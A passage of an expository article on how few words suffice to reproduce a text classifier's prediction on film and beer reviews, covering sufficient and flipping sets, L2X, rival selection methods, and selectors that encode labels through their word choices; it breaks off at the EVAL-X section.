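# How few words decide a text classifier's prediction on a long document

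## What does it mean for a few words to decide a prediction?

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into fixed categories, such as spam or not spam, sport or politics, praise or complaint. Most classifiers since the mid-2010s have been neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples instead of following rules that someone wrote down. One way to find out what a label depends on is to hide part of the document and run the classifier again. Researchers who did this with film reviews between 2016 and 2019 found that a very small part of the text was often enough to produce the same label. In one well-known case, ten words were enough to reproduce the original label for more than 90% of reviews, which averaged 231 words.

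*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) includes a 63-word review of a Gena Rowlands film. The reviewer found the film "unrealistic, boring and way too long", got tired of the heroine's struggle with herself, granted that the film might have some cinematic value, and wished to have skipped it. The review's true label is negative, and the classifier also predicts negative. A reader might guess that *unrealistic*, *boring*, *too* and *long* decide the prediction. If the classifier still predicts negative when the other 59 words are hidden, those four words are enough, at least for this classifier and this way of hiding words.

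### The classifiers and the reviews

A classifier outputs a probability for each category, and the label is the category with the highest probability. With two categories, one probability is enough, since 0.93 for positive leaves 0.07 for negative. The *full-document prediction* is the label or probability the classifier gives for the whole text. A *token* is the unit of text a model takes in, here usually a word.

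Networks compute with numbers, so they first look up each word in a table to get a list of numbers, called the word's *embedding*. Training adjusts the table, and words that affect the label in similar ways end up with similar embeddings. The simpler of the two networks that Chen and colleagues studied represented each word with 50 numbers.

That network was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides a set of pattern detectors along the text. Each detector covers a few neighbouring words at a time and applies the same weights at every position (Johnson and Zhang, 2015, *Effective Use of Word Order for Text Categorization with Convolutional Neural Networks*). A step called max-pooling then keeps only each detector's strongest response, and the last layers turn those responses into probabilities. Chen and colleagues used 250 detectors, each three words wide, and got about 90% of the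 test reviews right.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) goes through the text one word at a time and carries a memory along, a list of numbers $c$. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Cached Long Short-Term Memory Neural Networks for Document-Level Sentiment Classification*, give the update at word $t$ as

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t,$$

where $\tilde{c}_t$ is new content computed from the current word and the previous output, and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The "gates" $f_t$ and $i_t$ hold numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep and how much new content to write. Chen and colleagues stacked two LSTMs, one running over the words of each sentence and the other over the sentences. This network also reached about 90%.

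Both networks learned from the same collection of reviews, usually called IMDB after the website they come from. Maas, Daly, Pham and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (2011). The README file, available on Hugging Face as *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, lists 50,000 labelled reviews, half for training and half for testing, with equal numbers of positive and negative ones. No film has more than 30 reviews, and no film appears in both halves, so a classifier gains little by memorising titles and actors. The labels come from the reviewers' own scores out of ten, with 4 or less counted as negative and 7 or more as positive. The labelled data excludes reviews with scores in between. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page describes the remaining reviews as "highly polar", so findings from IMDB may not generalise to ordinary opinionated prose.

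### Sufficient sets and flipping sets

*Masking* means hiding tokens from the model. Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, deleted every occurrence of a word, which sets one count to zero in a classifier that uses word counts. Chen and colleagues replaced the embeddings of hidden words with zeros. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, preferred the average value found in the data, because zeros moved the predictions more than a neutral replacement should. No method is perfectly neutral, and a review with most of its words masked is unlike anything in the training data, which may distort the classifier's response.

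Let $x$ be a document of $n$ tokens and $f(x)_j$ the probability that the classifier gives to category $j$. Let $S$ be the set of tokens to keep and $\bar{S}$ the rest. The text $(x_S; z_{\bar{S}})$ keeps the tokens in $S$ and replaces the others with stand-ins $z$. $S$ is a *sufficient set* if the classifier gives this text the same label as $x$. The exact requirement depends on the stand-ins, and Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) distinguish three versions in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*.

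*Baseline* sufficiency uses one fixed stand-in, such as zeros or a special mask token:

$$\arg\max_j f(x_S; z_{\bar{S}})_j = \arg\max_j f(x)_j .$$

Here $\arg\max_j$ picks out the category with the highest probability, so the equation compares two labels.

*Probabilistic* sufficiency draws the stand-ins at random from some distribution $D$ and tolerates a small failure rate $\delta$:

$$\Pr_{z \sim D}\left[\arg\max_j f(z)_j = \arg\max_j f(x)_j \;\middle|\; z_S = x_S\right] \ge 1-\delta .$$

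*Robust* sufficiency allows no failures. The label has to hold for every stand-in within a permitted range $B(x)$:

$$\forall z \in B(x): \quad \arg\max_j f(x_S; z_{\bar{S}})_j = \arg\max_j f(x)_j .$$

A set of words can keep the label under almost any random replacement of the other words and still fail under a carefully chosen one. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, tested the robustness of word sets from Anchors, a method that looks for words which hold the label with high probability. On short film-review snippets, the sets for a CNN kept the label in 99.5% of random replacements on average, but none of them was robust. For a simpler network the average was 99.6%, and one set in eight was robust. The robustness test was harsh because it let each word outside the set move anywhere inside a box around its nearest neighbours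 in embedding space, including to points that match no actual word. If the permitted range is too wide, robust sufficiency stops being informative. For a ten-word snippet about a "gorgeously elaborate continuation" of *The Lord of the Rings*, even a fairly small range left the entire snippet as the smallest robust set.

Chen et al. and Carter et al. both tested the baseline version, each with one stand-in, so their results may not hold for other stand-ins.

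The whole document is always a sufficient set, so the small ones are of most interest, but "smallest" can mean two things. A *minimal* sufficient set is one that loses the label if any token is removed. A *minimum* sufficient set has the fewest tokens of any sufficient set in the document. Every minimum set is minimal, but a minimal set can be much larger than a minimum one. The formal literature, for instance *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), calls these sets "subset-minimal" and "cardinally-minimal" respectively.

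Conversely, a *flipping set* is a set of tokens whose removal changes the label. Martens and Provost built their method on minimal flipping sets, for advertisers who wanted to know why a system had blocked a web page. In one of their examples, removing six words, including *welcome*, changes a page's label from "adult content". *Welcome* makes sense here because adult sites often greet visitors with a notice about their age.

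### A worked example with eight words

Take the review "Superb, funny, clever, touching and warm, though slow" and a linear classifier, which adds up one weight per word. Suppose the weights are these:

| superb | funny | clever | touching | and | warm | though | slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | +3 | +3 | +2 | 0 | +2 | −1 | −2 |

The classifier also adds a constant of −3.5, so it labels a text positive only if the word weights sum to more than 3.5. Here they sum to 11, so the score is 7.5 and the label is positive.

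The first case is baseline masking, where hidden words count as zero. *Superb* alone scores 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, which is still positive, and no other single word scores above zero, so {superb} is the minimum sufficient set. The set {funny, touching} scores 1.5 and is also sufficient. It is minimal because neither word is sufficient alone (*funny* scores −0.5 and *touching* scores −1.5), but it isn't minimum because {superb} is smaller.

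To find the smallest flipping set, we remove the heaviest words one at a time until the score drops below zero. The score starts at 7.5 and falls to 3.5 without *superb*, to 0.5 without *funny* as well, and to −2.5 when *clever* is also removed, which flips the label. Removing two words can't flip it, because the heaviest pair carries only 7 points. Flipping the label therefore takes three removals, even though one word is enough to keep it.

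Now suppose we replace each hidden word with a word of weight +1 or −1, with equal chance. Keeping *superb* alone then preserves the label only half the time, while keeping *superb* and *funny* preserves it in 57 of 64 cases, about 89%. If the label must be preserved at least 80% of the time, the minimum set has two words.

In the robust version, each hidden position can take any weight from −2 to +4, and the worst case puts −2 in all of them. Keeping three words then fails (10 − 10 − 3.5 = −3.5), and keeping *superb*, *funny*, *clever* and *touching* just succeeds (12 − 8 − 3.5 = 0.5). The minimum set has grown from one word to four for the same review and classifier. The flipping sets, however, shrink. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) defines a flipping set in robust settings as one for which *some* permitted replacement changes the label. Two words are enough here, because replacing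 *superb* and *funny* with words of weight −2 lowers the score by 11, to −3.5.

*Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) proved that sorting is enough to find a smallest robust set for a linear classifier. The method ranks the words by how much each could lower the score in the worst case, then keeps words from the top until changing the rest can't change the label. This shortcut doesn't work for neural networks, because a word's effect in a network depends on the other words.

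Under baseline masking, adding a word to a sufficient set can make it insufficient. In the example, {superb} keeps the label, but {superb, slow} scores −1.5 and loses it. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that probabilistic sufficiency is also non-monotonic. Adding a word can't make a set insufficient under robust sufficiency, because fixing another word only removes some of the replacements under which the label already held.

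For that reason, a robust sufficient set is minimal exactly when it shares at least one word with every minimal robust flipping set and would no longer do so if any of its words were removed. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established this rule, and *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) restates it. The rule fails under baseline masking. Removing *funny*, *clever* and *touching* takes the score to −0.5 and flips the label, yet this flipping set shares no word with the sufficient set {superb}. The label flips even though *superb* is still in the text, because *though* and *slow* are also there and contribute −3 points. Without them, the score would be 2.5.

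### The model, the task and the document

To say that ten words decide the prediction on a film review means that this model gives the same label when all the other words are masked. It is a claim about the model rather than about film reviews, and another model may need different words. Carter and colleagues trained an LSTM and a CNN to rate the aroma of beers from written reviews, extracted sufficient sets for each, and fed them to the other. The sets usually failed to reproduce the decision. Sentences that a person had marked as being about aroma did not reliably preserve the LSTM's output either. Martens and Provost similarly distinguish explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works. The two coincide only to the extent that the model is right about the world.

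Whether the *task* needs few words depends on the labels and the collection, and one could use any method to find out. Two-way sentiment on IMDB seems easy. Johnson and Zhang found that a linear classifier that used only which words occurred in a review, not their order, got 11.4% of the test reviews wrong, while their best CNN got 7.7% wrong. Accuracy was much lower on the ten-way version, where the model has to predict the reviewer's exact score. The best model that Xu and colleagues tested, on a separate collection of longer IMDB reviews, was right 46.2% of the time. The two-way task seems easy largely because it asks for a coarse judgment of reviews with strong opinions. The linear classifier's success is evidence that word order matters little for this task, but it doesn't show how many words are needed, because the classifier adds up every word in the review.

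A document can also have a small sufficient set and still hold plenty of other evidence. In the eight-word review, *superb* is sufficient by itself, but without it the remaining praise still gives a comfortably positive score of 3.5. To learn how much evidence a document holds, one has to remove the sufficient set and look at what is left.

Even if the claim is only about the model, the usual test is lenient, because it compares labels and ignores probabilities. Suppose the linear classifier turns its score $s$ into a probability by the standard formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The full review then gets a probability of 0.999 for positive, while *superb* alone gets 0.62, which gives the same label but is much closer to a guess. Adding *funny* raises the probability to 0.97, and adding *clever* as well raises it above 0.99. So one word is enough to reproduce the label, but it takes three to come close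 to the original probability. Carter and colleagues avoid part of the problem by requiring the model's output to stay above a chosen threshold, which was 0.85 for the beers' aroma ratings.

A further weakness of two-way labels is that every masked text must receive one of them, even a completely blank text. The linear classifier gives a blank text −3.5, hence "negative", so the empty set is already sufficient for every review it labels negative. The procedure of Carter and colleagues returns no set in such cases, on the grounds that no particular word is responsible for a default decision. Chen and colleagues measured their ten-word selections by what they named *post-hoc accuracy*, the share of documents on which the original model, given only the selected tokens, repeats its full-document label. This measure does not exclude default decisions. On a balanced collection like IMDB, a two-way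 classifier that is right most of the time and always gives blank text the same label will match about half of its own full-document labels with no words at all, so the scale effectively starts near 50%. With ten equally common labels, it would start near 10%.

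## Can ten words reproduce the prediction on a whole review?

The claim that ten words are enough goes back to L2X ("Learning to Explain"), a method Chen and colleagues published in 2018. L2X trains a *selector*, a separate neural network that reads the whole review and chooses which words to keep. In the best-known test, a CNN given only the ten selected words predicted the same label as it had from the full review for 90.8% of reviews. With blank text, it would match about 50% of the time, so the 90.8% figure means little without results from other ways of choosing ten words.

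### How L2X learns to choose words

Chen and colleagues state the selector's goal in terms of *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Write $X$ for a review, $X_S$ for the $k$ words that the selector keeps, and $Y$ for a label drawn with the classifier's own probabilities. The selector should maximise

$$I(X_S;Y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P_m(Y\mid X_S)}{P_m(Y)}\right].$$

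Here $P_m(Y)$ is the classifier's probability for the label across all reviews, $P_m(Y\mid X_S)$ is its probability given only the kept words, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The formula doesn't use the true labels, so if the classifier mistakes a complaint for praise, the selector is meant to find the words that led to the mistake.

Since $P_m(Y)$ doesn't depend on the selector, only $P_m(Y\mid X_S)$ matters. For each review, the best possible selector picks the words that make the classifier's label least surprising, where surprise is $\log(1/P_m(Y\mid x_S))$. If the classifier is certain that a review is positive, words that make "positive" 90% likely give a surprise of about 0.11, and words that make it only 50% likely give 0.69.

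Unfortunately, nobody can compute this quantity for a real classifier. The classifier gives probabilities for whole reviews, and its probability given ten words alone would be an average over every possible review that contains them. L2X therefore trains a companion network $Q$ to guess the classifier's output from the kept words. However good or bad the guesses are,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_m(Y\mid X_S)\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log Q(Y\mid X_S)\right],$$

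with equality only if the companion's probabilities are exactly right. The right-hand side is a *variational lower bound*. It is computable, and the true quantity can't be lower, so L2X trains the selector and the companion together to raise it. One companion network can handle every set of words, because it always receives a text of the same length, with zeros in place of the hidden words' embeddings.

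The remaining problem is how to choose the ten words. A 231-word review contains about $10^{17}$ different sets of ten words, far too many to try. Networks learn by making small adjustments that follow the slope of the objective, but a hard choice has no slope, because a slightly higher weight for *boring* changes nothing until *boring* is among the ten chosen words.

L2X gets around this with the *Gumbel-softmax* trick. To draw one word at random with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_d$, one can add a random number $G_i$ to each $\log p_i$ and take the word with the highest total. If $G_i=-\log(-\log u_i)$, with $u_i$ uniform between 0 and 1, word $i$ wins with probability exactly $p_i$. L2X replaces "take the highest" with a graded version:

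$$C_i=\frac{\exp\{(\log p_i+G_i)/\tau\}}{\sum_{j}\exp\{(\log p_j+G_j)/\tau\}}.$$

The number $\tau$ is called the temperature. Suppose three words have totals of 1.0, 0.8 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their shares $C_i$ are 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17. At 0.1, the value that Chen and colleagues used, the shares are 0.88, 0.12 and almost nothing, which is close to a real choice but still varies smoothly with the weights. L2X makes $k$ such draws and gives each word the largest share it got in any of them, $V_i$. The companion network, now written $g$, reads the review with each embedding multiplied by its $V_i$, and training maximises

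$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{y}P_m(y\mid X)\,\log g(V\odot X)_y\right].$$

The draws are independent, so the same word can be picked several times. A selector that puts half its probability on one word will pick that word in about five of its ten draws, and the companion then sees far fewer than ten different words. *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations* (Xie and Ermon, 2019) fixed this by adding random numbers to the words' scores once and taking a graded version of the top $k$ totals. *Gradient Estimation with Stochastic Softmax Tricks* (2020) used a scheme on beer reviews in which the choice of one word can depend on the choice of others. It tended to pick runs of neighbouring words, while simpler schemes picked scattered ones.

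After training, L2X no longer selects words at random. The selector reads the review once and gives every word a weight, and L2X keeps the $k$ words with the highest weights.

The companion network only stands in for the classifier, and *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) accordingly classes L2X as a "surrogate" method. L2X learns to choose words that are informative to the companion, while post-hoc accuracy depends on the original classifier's output for those words. The two networks were quite different in the CNN experiment. The companion averaged the embeddings it received, which discards word order, while the CNN processes three neighbouring words at a time. The selector also receives the whole review before it chooses, and critics have argued that its choice of words can itself encode the answer.

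Chen and colleagues first tested L2X on four artificial data sets, where they knew which of ten input numbers mattered. In one, the first number determined which of the others mattered. L2X ranked the relevant numbers better than five other methods on that data set and one other, and was among the best on the remaining two. Chen and colleagues report no such comparison for the film reviews.

### The two film-review experiments

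Chen and colleagues cut or padded every review to 400 words for the CNN and kept ten, about 4% of an average review. The CNN's prediction from those ten words matched its original prediction 90.8% of the time. This post-hoc accuracy is 82% of the way from the 50% floor to perfect agreement.

For the LSTM, the selector kept one sentence from each review, out of an average of 10.7. Given only that sentence, the LSTM predicted the same label as it did for the full review in 84.9% of cases according to the results table, or 84.4% according to the text. Either figure is about 69% of the way from the floor to full agreement.

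An average sentence in these reviews has about 22 words, so the LSTM usually received twice as many words as the CNN, yet it reproduced its whole-review label less often. The classifiers differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but the selectors also differ greatly in how freely they can choose. A word selector can take *captivating* from the middle of a review and *wonderful* from its last line, while a sentence selector has about eleven options, each containing filler. I expect this explains much of the gap, though no one in this study ran both kinds of selection on the same classifier.

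### Rival methods and random words

Xie and Ermon replicated the original results, getting 90.7% for L2X with ten words and 82.9% with one sentence. Their own sampling scheme raised these figures to 91.7% and 83.2%.

In *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation*, Liang, Bai and colleagues (2020) trained a CNN of the same kind and used nine methods to pick ten words from each review. Several of these were *attribution methods*, which score each word for its contribution to the prediction, so the ten highest-scoring words can be selected. L2X reached 89.2%. LIME, which repeatedly hides random words and fits one weight per word to the classifier's outputs, reached 89.8%. Even the plain gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each word's input and takes almost no compute, reached 85.6%. For this CNN, the ten-word result therefore depends little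 on using L2X in particular.

The same comparison includes VIBI, a method related to L2X. *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach* (Bang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) presents VIBI, which is designed to avoid redundant selections. It should select "great, thought-provoking" over "great, great". VIBI scored 90.8%, hardly more than L2X.

Agreement varies much more on another classifier. *An Additive Instance-wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test on a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. The GRU got 85.4% of test reviews right. Agreement with its predictions fell to 84.8% for L2X and 56.8% for VIBI, while the paper's own method, AIM, reached 99.6%.

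| Who chose the ten words | Chen and colleagues, CNN | Xie and Ermon, CNN | Liang and colleagues, CNN | Vo and colleagues, GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 90.8% | 90.7% | 89.2% | 84.8% |
| LIME | – | – | 89.8% | 79.0% |
| VIBI | – | – | 90.8% | 56.8% |
| Gradient | – | – | 85.6% | – |
| Kernel SHAP | – | – | 50.2% | – |
| The study's own method | – | 91.7% | 98.5% | 99.6% |

None of these studies reports a score for ten words picked at random, the most obvious comparison. The results for Kernel SHAP, an attribution method that estimates each word's average contribution across many partly hidden texts, are a rough substitute because the ten words it picked were nearly irrelevant to the CNN. Deleting them left the label unchanged on 99.2% of reviews. Given only those words, the CNN matched its original labels 50.2% of the time, almost exactly the floor.

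Ten random words should match the prediction on the whole review somewhat more than half the time, because they sometimes include a word that strongly indicates the label. Suppose that ten of a review's 231 words are each strong enough to fix the label, and that the classifier falls back on one default label when it sees none of them. A random ten-word sample then includes at least one strong word 36% of the time. If the default label matches in half of the remaining cases, total agreement is about 68%. The true figure depends on how many strong words reviews contain, but on this guess L2X's lead over random words would be nearer 20 points than 40.

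Vo and colleagues also tested a CNN that sorted news items into four topics. With ten words, L2X reached 90.1%, while guessing would score about 25% if the labels were evenly spread. But the news items they print have fewer than fifty words, so ten words are a much larger share of the text than in a film review.

### Readers who see only ten words

Chen and colleagues also asked paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to guess the sentiment of 500 test reviews from the ten words selected in each, with neighbouring words kept together on the screen. Their averaged answers agreed with the CNN's label 84.4% of the time. With one sentence per review, agreement with the LSTM was 77.4%.

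Some selections contained no sentiment, or equal amounts of praise and complaint. These counted as neutral, and Chen and colleagues left them out when computing the accuracy, without reporting how many there were. They note that 84.4% is higher than the 83.3% an earlier study found for people reading full reviews. This is weak evidence that ten words are easier to judge than a whole review, because the two figures come from different experiments and leaving out unclear cases inflates the first.

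Vo and colleagues asked 30 university students to judge 50 reviews from ten words each, once for each of three methods of choosing the words: AIM, L2X and LIME. The students weren't told which method had chosen the words, and the GRU had labelled all the reviews correctly. Students could answer "neutral / can't decide". Vo and colleagues report the share of these answers but exclude them from accuracy. The last column below counts them as failures.

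| Who chose the ten words | Correct, neutral answers excluded | Neutral answers | Correct, out of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 90.1% | 8.4% | about 83% |
| L2X | 83.0% | 12.2% | about 73% |
| LIME | 84.1% | 19.2% | about 68% |

LIME does slightly better than L2X when undecided answers are excluded, but clearly worse when they are counted. The exact percentages deserve little weight because they come from only 50 reviews, all of which the classifier got right.

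Liang and colleagues dealt with unclear cases by making readers guess. Twenty employees of Tencent, the company behind most of the study, judged 500 reviews. When they saw L2X's words, they matched the CNN's label 83.5% of the time. That is close to the original 84.4%, so excluding neutral cases probably did not inflate the first result much. With kernel SHAP's words, they matched it 53.2% of the time, barely better than chance. People and the CNN seem to fail on the same selections, which suggests that the CNN mostly reacts to words that people also recognise as praise or complaint.

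### Why the label changes on a tenth of the reviews

The CNN gave the ten words a different label from the full text on 9.2% of reviews, or about 2,300 in a test set of 25,000. These changes may not be spread evenly between positive and negative reviews. If the CNN labels a nearly empty text negative by default, the changes could all fall on positive reviews, about 18% of which would then change label. Chen and colleagues give no breakdown by label.

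Most of these labels probably changed because the selector chose the wrong words, not because the review needed more than ten. In later results, the best selectors found ten sufficient words for 98.5% of reviews on the CNN of Liang and colleagues and for 99.6% on the GRU. When Vo and colleagues trained L2X to keep 5, 10 and 20 words, it scored 83.4%, 84.8% and 84.1%, so going beyond ten did not help.

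Xie and Ermon show that L2X dropped part of a six-word review, "read the book forget the movie", even though it could pick ten words. The classifier's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.52. In an example from Vo and colleagues, L2X used one of its ten picks on padding, the filler that brings short reviews up to a fixed length. Its rankings also change with the number of words it is trained to pick. For an enthusiastic review of the show *Riverdance*, *amazing* was among the top five words when L2X was trained to pick five, missing when it was trained to pick ten, and ninth when it was trained to pick twenty.

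The classifier's confidence can fall even when its label stays the same. Vo and colleagues measured confidence in log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of the original label. Keeping only L2X's ten words lowered the log-odds by 2.63 on average. A drop of that size would take the GRU's confidence in a label from 99% to about 88%. With AIM's words, the log-odds rose slightly, by 0.20.

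AIM does so well partly because it trains on the original classifier's predictions on masked text, which is what post-hoc accuracy measures. It gives each word one weight per label and adjusts the weights until their sum over the visible words matches the classifier's predictions on many partly masked copies of the review. A selector chooses which copies to try. When the copies were masked at random instead, agreement dropped from 99.6% to 61.7%. Phillips, Goh and Hodas (2019), in *Explanatory Masks for Neural Network Interpretability*, had also trained through the original classifier, using masks that weaken words instead of hiding them. Their GRU's accuracy on the true labels fell only from 84.7% to 81.8%.

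AIM also uses the label it has to reproduce when choosing words. It looks up the classifier's prediction, then takes the ten words with the highest weights for that label. The selector of Liang and colleagues also receives the classifier's output, and without that input its score fell from 98.5% to 92.5%.

Vo and colleagues then used AIM to select words that favoured a chosen label, regardless of what the classifier had predicted. From ten words selected for one label, the GRU predicted that label on 98.1% of test reviews, and the figure for the other label was 99.0%. The two sets of words hardly overlapped. So for at least 97% of the reviews, the GRU would predict either label if given the right ten words.

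One example is a review that calls a short film the finest the writer has ever seen. For "positive", AIM picks words such as *perfect*, *brilliant*, *beautiful* and *finest*. For "negative", it picks words such as *stupidity*, *banality*, *just* and *might*. The reviewer used *stupidity* and *banality* to describe the surrounding culture, not the film. A set of ten words that reproduces the prediction is therefore easy to find, and its existence alone does not show that the classifier relied on those words when classifying the whole review.

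## Does the choice of words carry the answer by itself?

L2X's selector reads the whole review before it picks ten words. It can therefore predict the label first and then choose words in a way that reveals it. For example, a selector could keep the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. Anyone who knew this rule could tell the label from the position of the kept word, even if that word were *the*.

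Whether this undermines the ten-word result depends on how the classifier that receives the selected words was trained. If it was trained alongside the selector, it can learn to infer the answer from which words the selector picks. A classifier trained separately on full reviews can't learn this, but a selector can still sway its prediction by keeping only the words on one side of a mixed review.

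### Models that predict from selected words only

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a pair of networks to rate beers from written reviews. The selector takes the full review and selects which words to keep. The predictor receives only those words and predicts the reviewer's rating. The kept words are the model's *rationale*, the text that serves as the reason for the prediction. Unlike L2X, which explains an existing classifier, the pair is itself the classifier, so its accuracy is evidence of how well a predictor can do on the task when it receives only a few words.

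Nobody tells the selector which words matter. Training lowers the cost

$$\lVert \mathrm{enc}(z,x)-y\rVert^2+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t |z_t-z_{t-1}| ,$$

where $z_t$ is 1 if the selector keeps word $t$ and 0 otherwise, $\mathrm{enc}(z,x)$ is the predictor's rating from the kept words, and $y$ is the true rating. The number $\lambda_1$ sets a price for every kept word. The number $\lambda_2$ sets a price for every switch between keeping and dropping, which favours whole phrases over scattered words.

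The reviews averaged 145 words and came with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. The selector kept 14% of the words for appearance, about 20 per review, and 7% for each of the other two, about ten per review. Lei and colleagues checked these words against reviews in which people had marked what each sentence was about. Of the words kept for appearance, 96.3% came from sentences about appearance, and the matching figures for smell and palate were 95.1% and 80.2%. So the selector found the right topic, but whether its words were enough to predict the rating has to be judged from the prediction error. With the full text, the squared error on ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1 was 0.0087, a typical error of just under half a star out of five. Predictions from the selected words came close to that.

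In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) reran the method with two labels, good or poor appearance, so that they could measure accuracy in the usual sense. Given 10% of the words, the predictor got 82.1% of the reviews right, against 87.6% for a classifier given all the words. They also trained a predictor on random words, a comparison missing from the L2X experiments on film reviews, and it got 65.7% right from 10% of the words. Random words may do worse on beer reviews than on other documents, because most of the words in a beer review are about something other than appearance.

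Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, changed how the selector learns. Lei and colleagues had trained theirs by sampling selections and reinforcing the ones that led to a low loss. Bastings and colleagues gave each word a random number between 0 and 1, stretched the range slightly at both ends, then set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Many words therefore get exactly 0 or 1, while the values in between still provide a gradient for training. The method also lets the user set the share of text to keep.

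They tested it on single sentences with five labels, from very negative to very positive. With about 40% of the text, the model matched the full-text classifier on the validation data, which researchers use for tuning. On the test data it scored 45.8%, against 47.4% for the full-text classifier and 42.2% for the older trial-and-error selector. Sentences in the two-label version of this collection average 19 words, so 40% is seven or eight words. That is slightly fewer than L2X's ten, but about ten times the share of the text. The two percentages aren't comparable, because a longer text has more words to choose from and choosing between two labels takes less information than choosing among five.

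In *Robust Text Classifier on Test-Time Budgets*, Parvez, Chang and colleagues (2018) tried to speed up classification by using a fast selector to delete words before a slower classifier processes the text. They trained the classifier on several copies of the training texts, each with a different proportion of words removed. On IMDB reviews averaging 240 words, it got 92.0% right with 91% of the words kept, while the ordinary classifier got 91.0% right from the full text. The new classifier got 92.1% right at a setting that saved no time, so the extra point probably comes from the training rather than from leaving words out.

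| Model | Texts | Labels | Words kept | Accuracy, kept words | Accuracy, full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector of Lei and colleagues, rerun by Yu and colleagues | Beer reviews | 2 | 10% | 82.1% | 87.6% |
| Random words, Yu and colleagues | Beer reviews | 2 | 10% | 65.7% | 87.6% |
| Bastings and colleagues | Single sentences | 5 | about 40% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| Parvez and colleagues | Film reviews | 2 | 91% | 92.0% | 91.0% |

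Dropping one word in eleven is weak evidence of how few words are enough. But unlike the others, the selectors of Parvez and colleagues score each word by itself, from its embedding or its weight in a simple linear classifier. If such a selector keeps *terrible* in one review, it keeps *terrible* in all of them. Because it doesn't use the rest of the review, it can't work out the label and signal it through its choice of words.

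### A code between two networks

The selectors of Lei and colleagues and of Bastings and colleagues take the whole text as input and train together with the predictor. When Yu and colleagues gave the selector a forecast of the label as an extra input, accuracy from 10% of the words rose from 82.1% to 87.1%, almost the full-text level. But the share of kept words that came from sentences about appearance fell from 86.1% to 68.4%. Better predictions from less relevant words are what one would expect if the selector had started to signal the label through its choice of words. It could do this with any harmless convention, such as keeping full stops in positive reviews and commas in negative ones. Yu and colleagues call such rationales *degenerate*.

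A second experiment strengthens the case. The selector kept an average of eight words from short passages that discussed only appearance. Yu and colleagues then trained another network to predict the label from the remaining words.

| How the words were chosen | Accuracy, kept words | Accuracy, leftover words |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Selector of Lei and colleagues | 81.4% | 74.6% |
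| Selector with a forecast of the label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same, with a penalty on informative leftovers | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The third row is suspicious because removing the selector's eight words did less damage than removing random words, yet those eight words predicted the label almost as well as the full passage, which gave 87.1%. If they were ordinary evidence, removing them should have hurt more. Possibly the network given the leftover words inferred the label from which words were missing, but that would also require the selector to encode the label in its choice of words.

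The method in the last row remedies this by penalizing the selector when the leftover network predicts the label too well from the unselected words, so the selector has to keep the words that predict the label. On the longer reviews, this raised the share of words from the right sentences back to 85.7%, with an accuracy of 86.2%.

Some codes are harder to recognise. In one test with a different split between good and poor ratings, the selector of Lei and colleagues tended to keep colour words such as *yellow* and *dark-brown*. Yu and colleagues suspect that the selector and the classifier were using some colours to signal a positive rating and others a negative one. Accuracy was 76.4%, well below the 82.3% from full text, which is consistent with a code that worked on the training reviews but failed on new ones. However, colour words can also be real evidence about a beer's appearance, as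 in the complaint "washed out yellow".

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that the problem comes from the training objective itself. Their lemma assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many features (such as words or pixels) as labels, and that the objective penalizes each feature kept. Under these conditions, the best possible selector and predictor keep at most one feature per input.

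Suppose each label is assigned a position in the text. The selector works out the label from the full input and keeps only the word at that label's position. The predictor then identifies the label from the position alone. This pair makes no mistakes, so a pair that keeps more features can't predict any better and is penalized more.

A related lemma covers uncertain labels, where the selector has to convey a probability. This takes more than the single bit needed to name one of two labels, but the choice of words has ample capacity. The selector can choose ten words from a 231-word review in about $10^{17}$ ways, so the choice can carry about 56 bits of information.

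Jethani and colleagues also trained L2X on images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, and let it keep only one pixel per image. Its predictor named the right digit 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw the whole image. One pixel's value can't identify a digit that reliably, so nearly all the information must have come from *which* pixel the selector kept.

The film-review version of L2X had less opportunity for this trick. Its companion network for the CNN ignored word order, so a word's position in the review couldn't affect its output. Any code would have had to depend on which words were chosen, as with the commas and full stops.

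### EVAL-X and REAL-X

The remedy that Jethani and colleagues propose is to score the selections with a network that had no chance to learn the code. They call it EVAL-X. For each training example, a coin flip decides for every feature whether to keep it, and the evaluator $q$ learns to predict the label from what is left:

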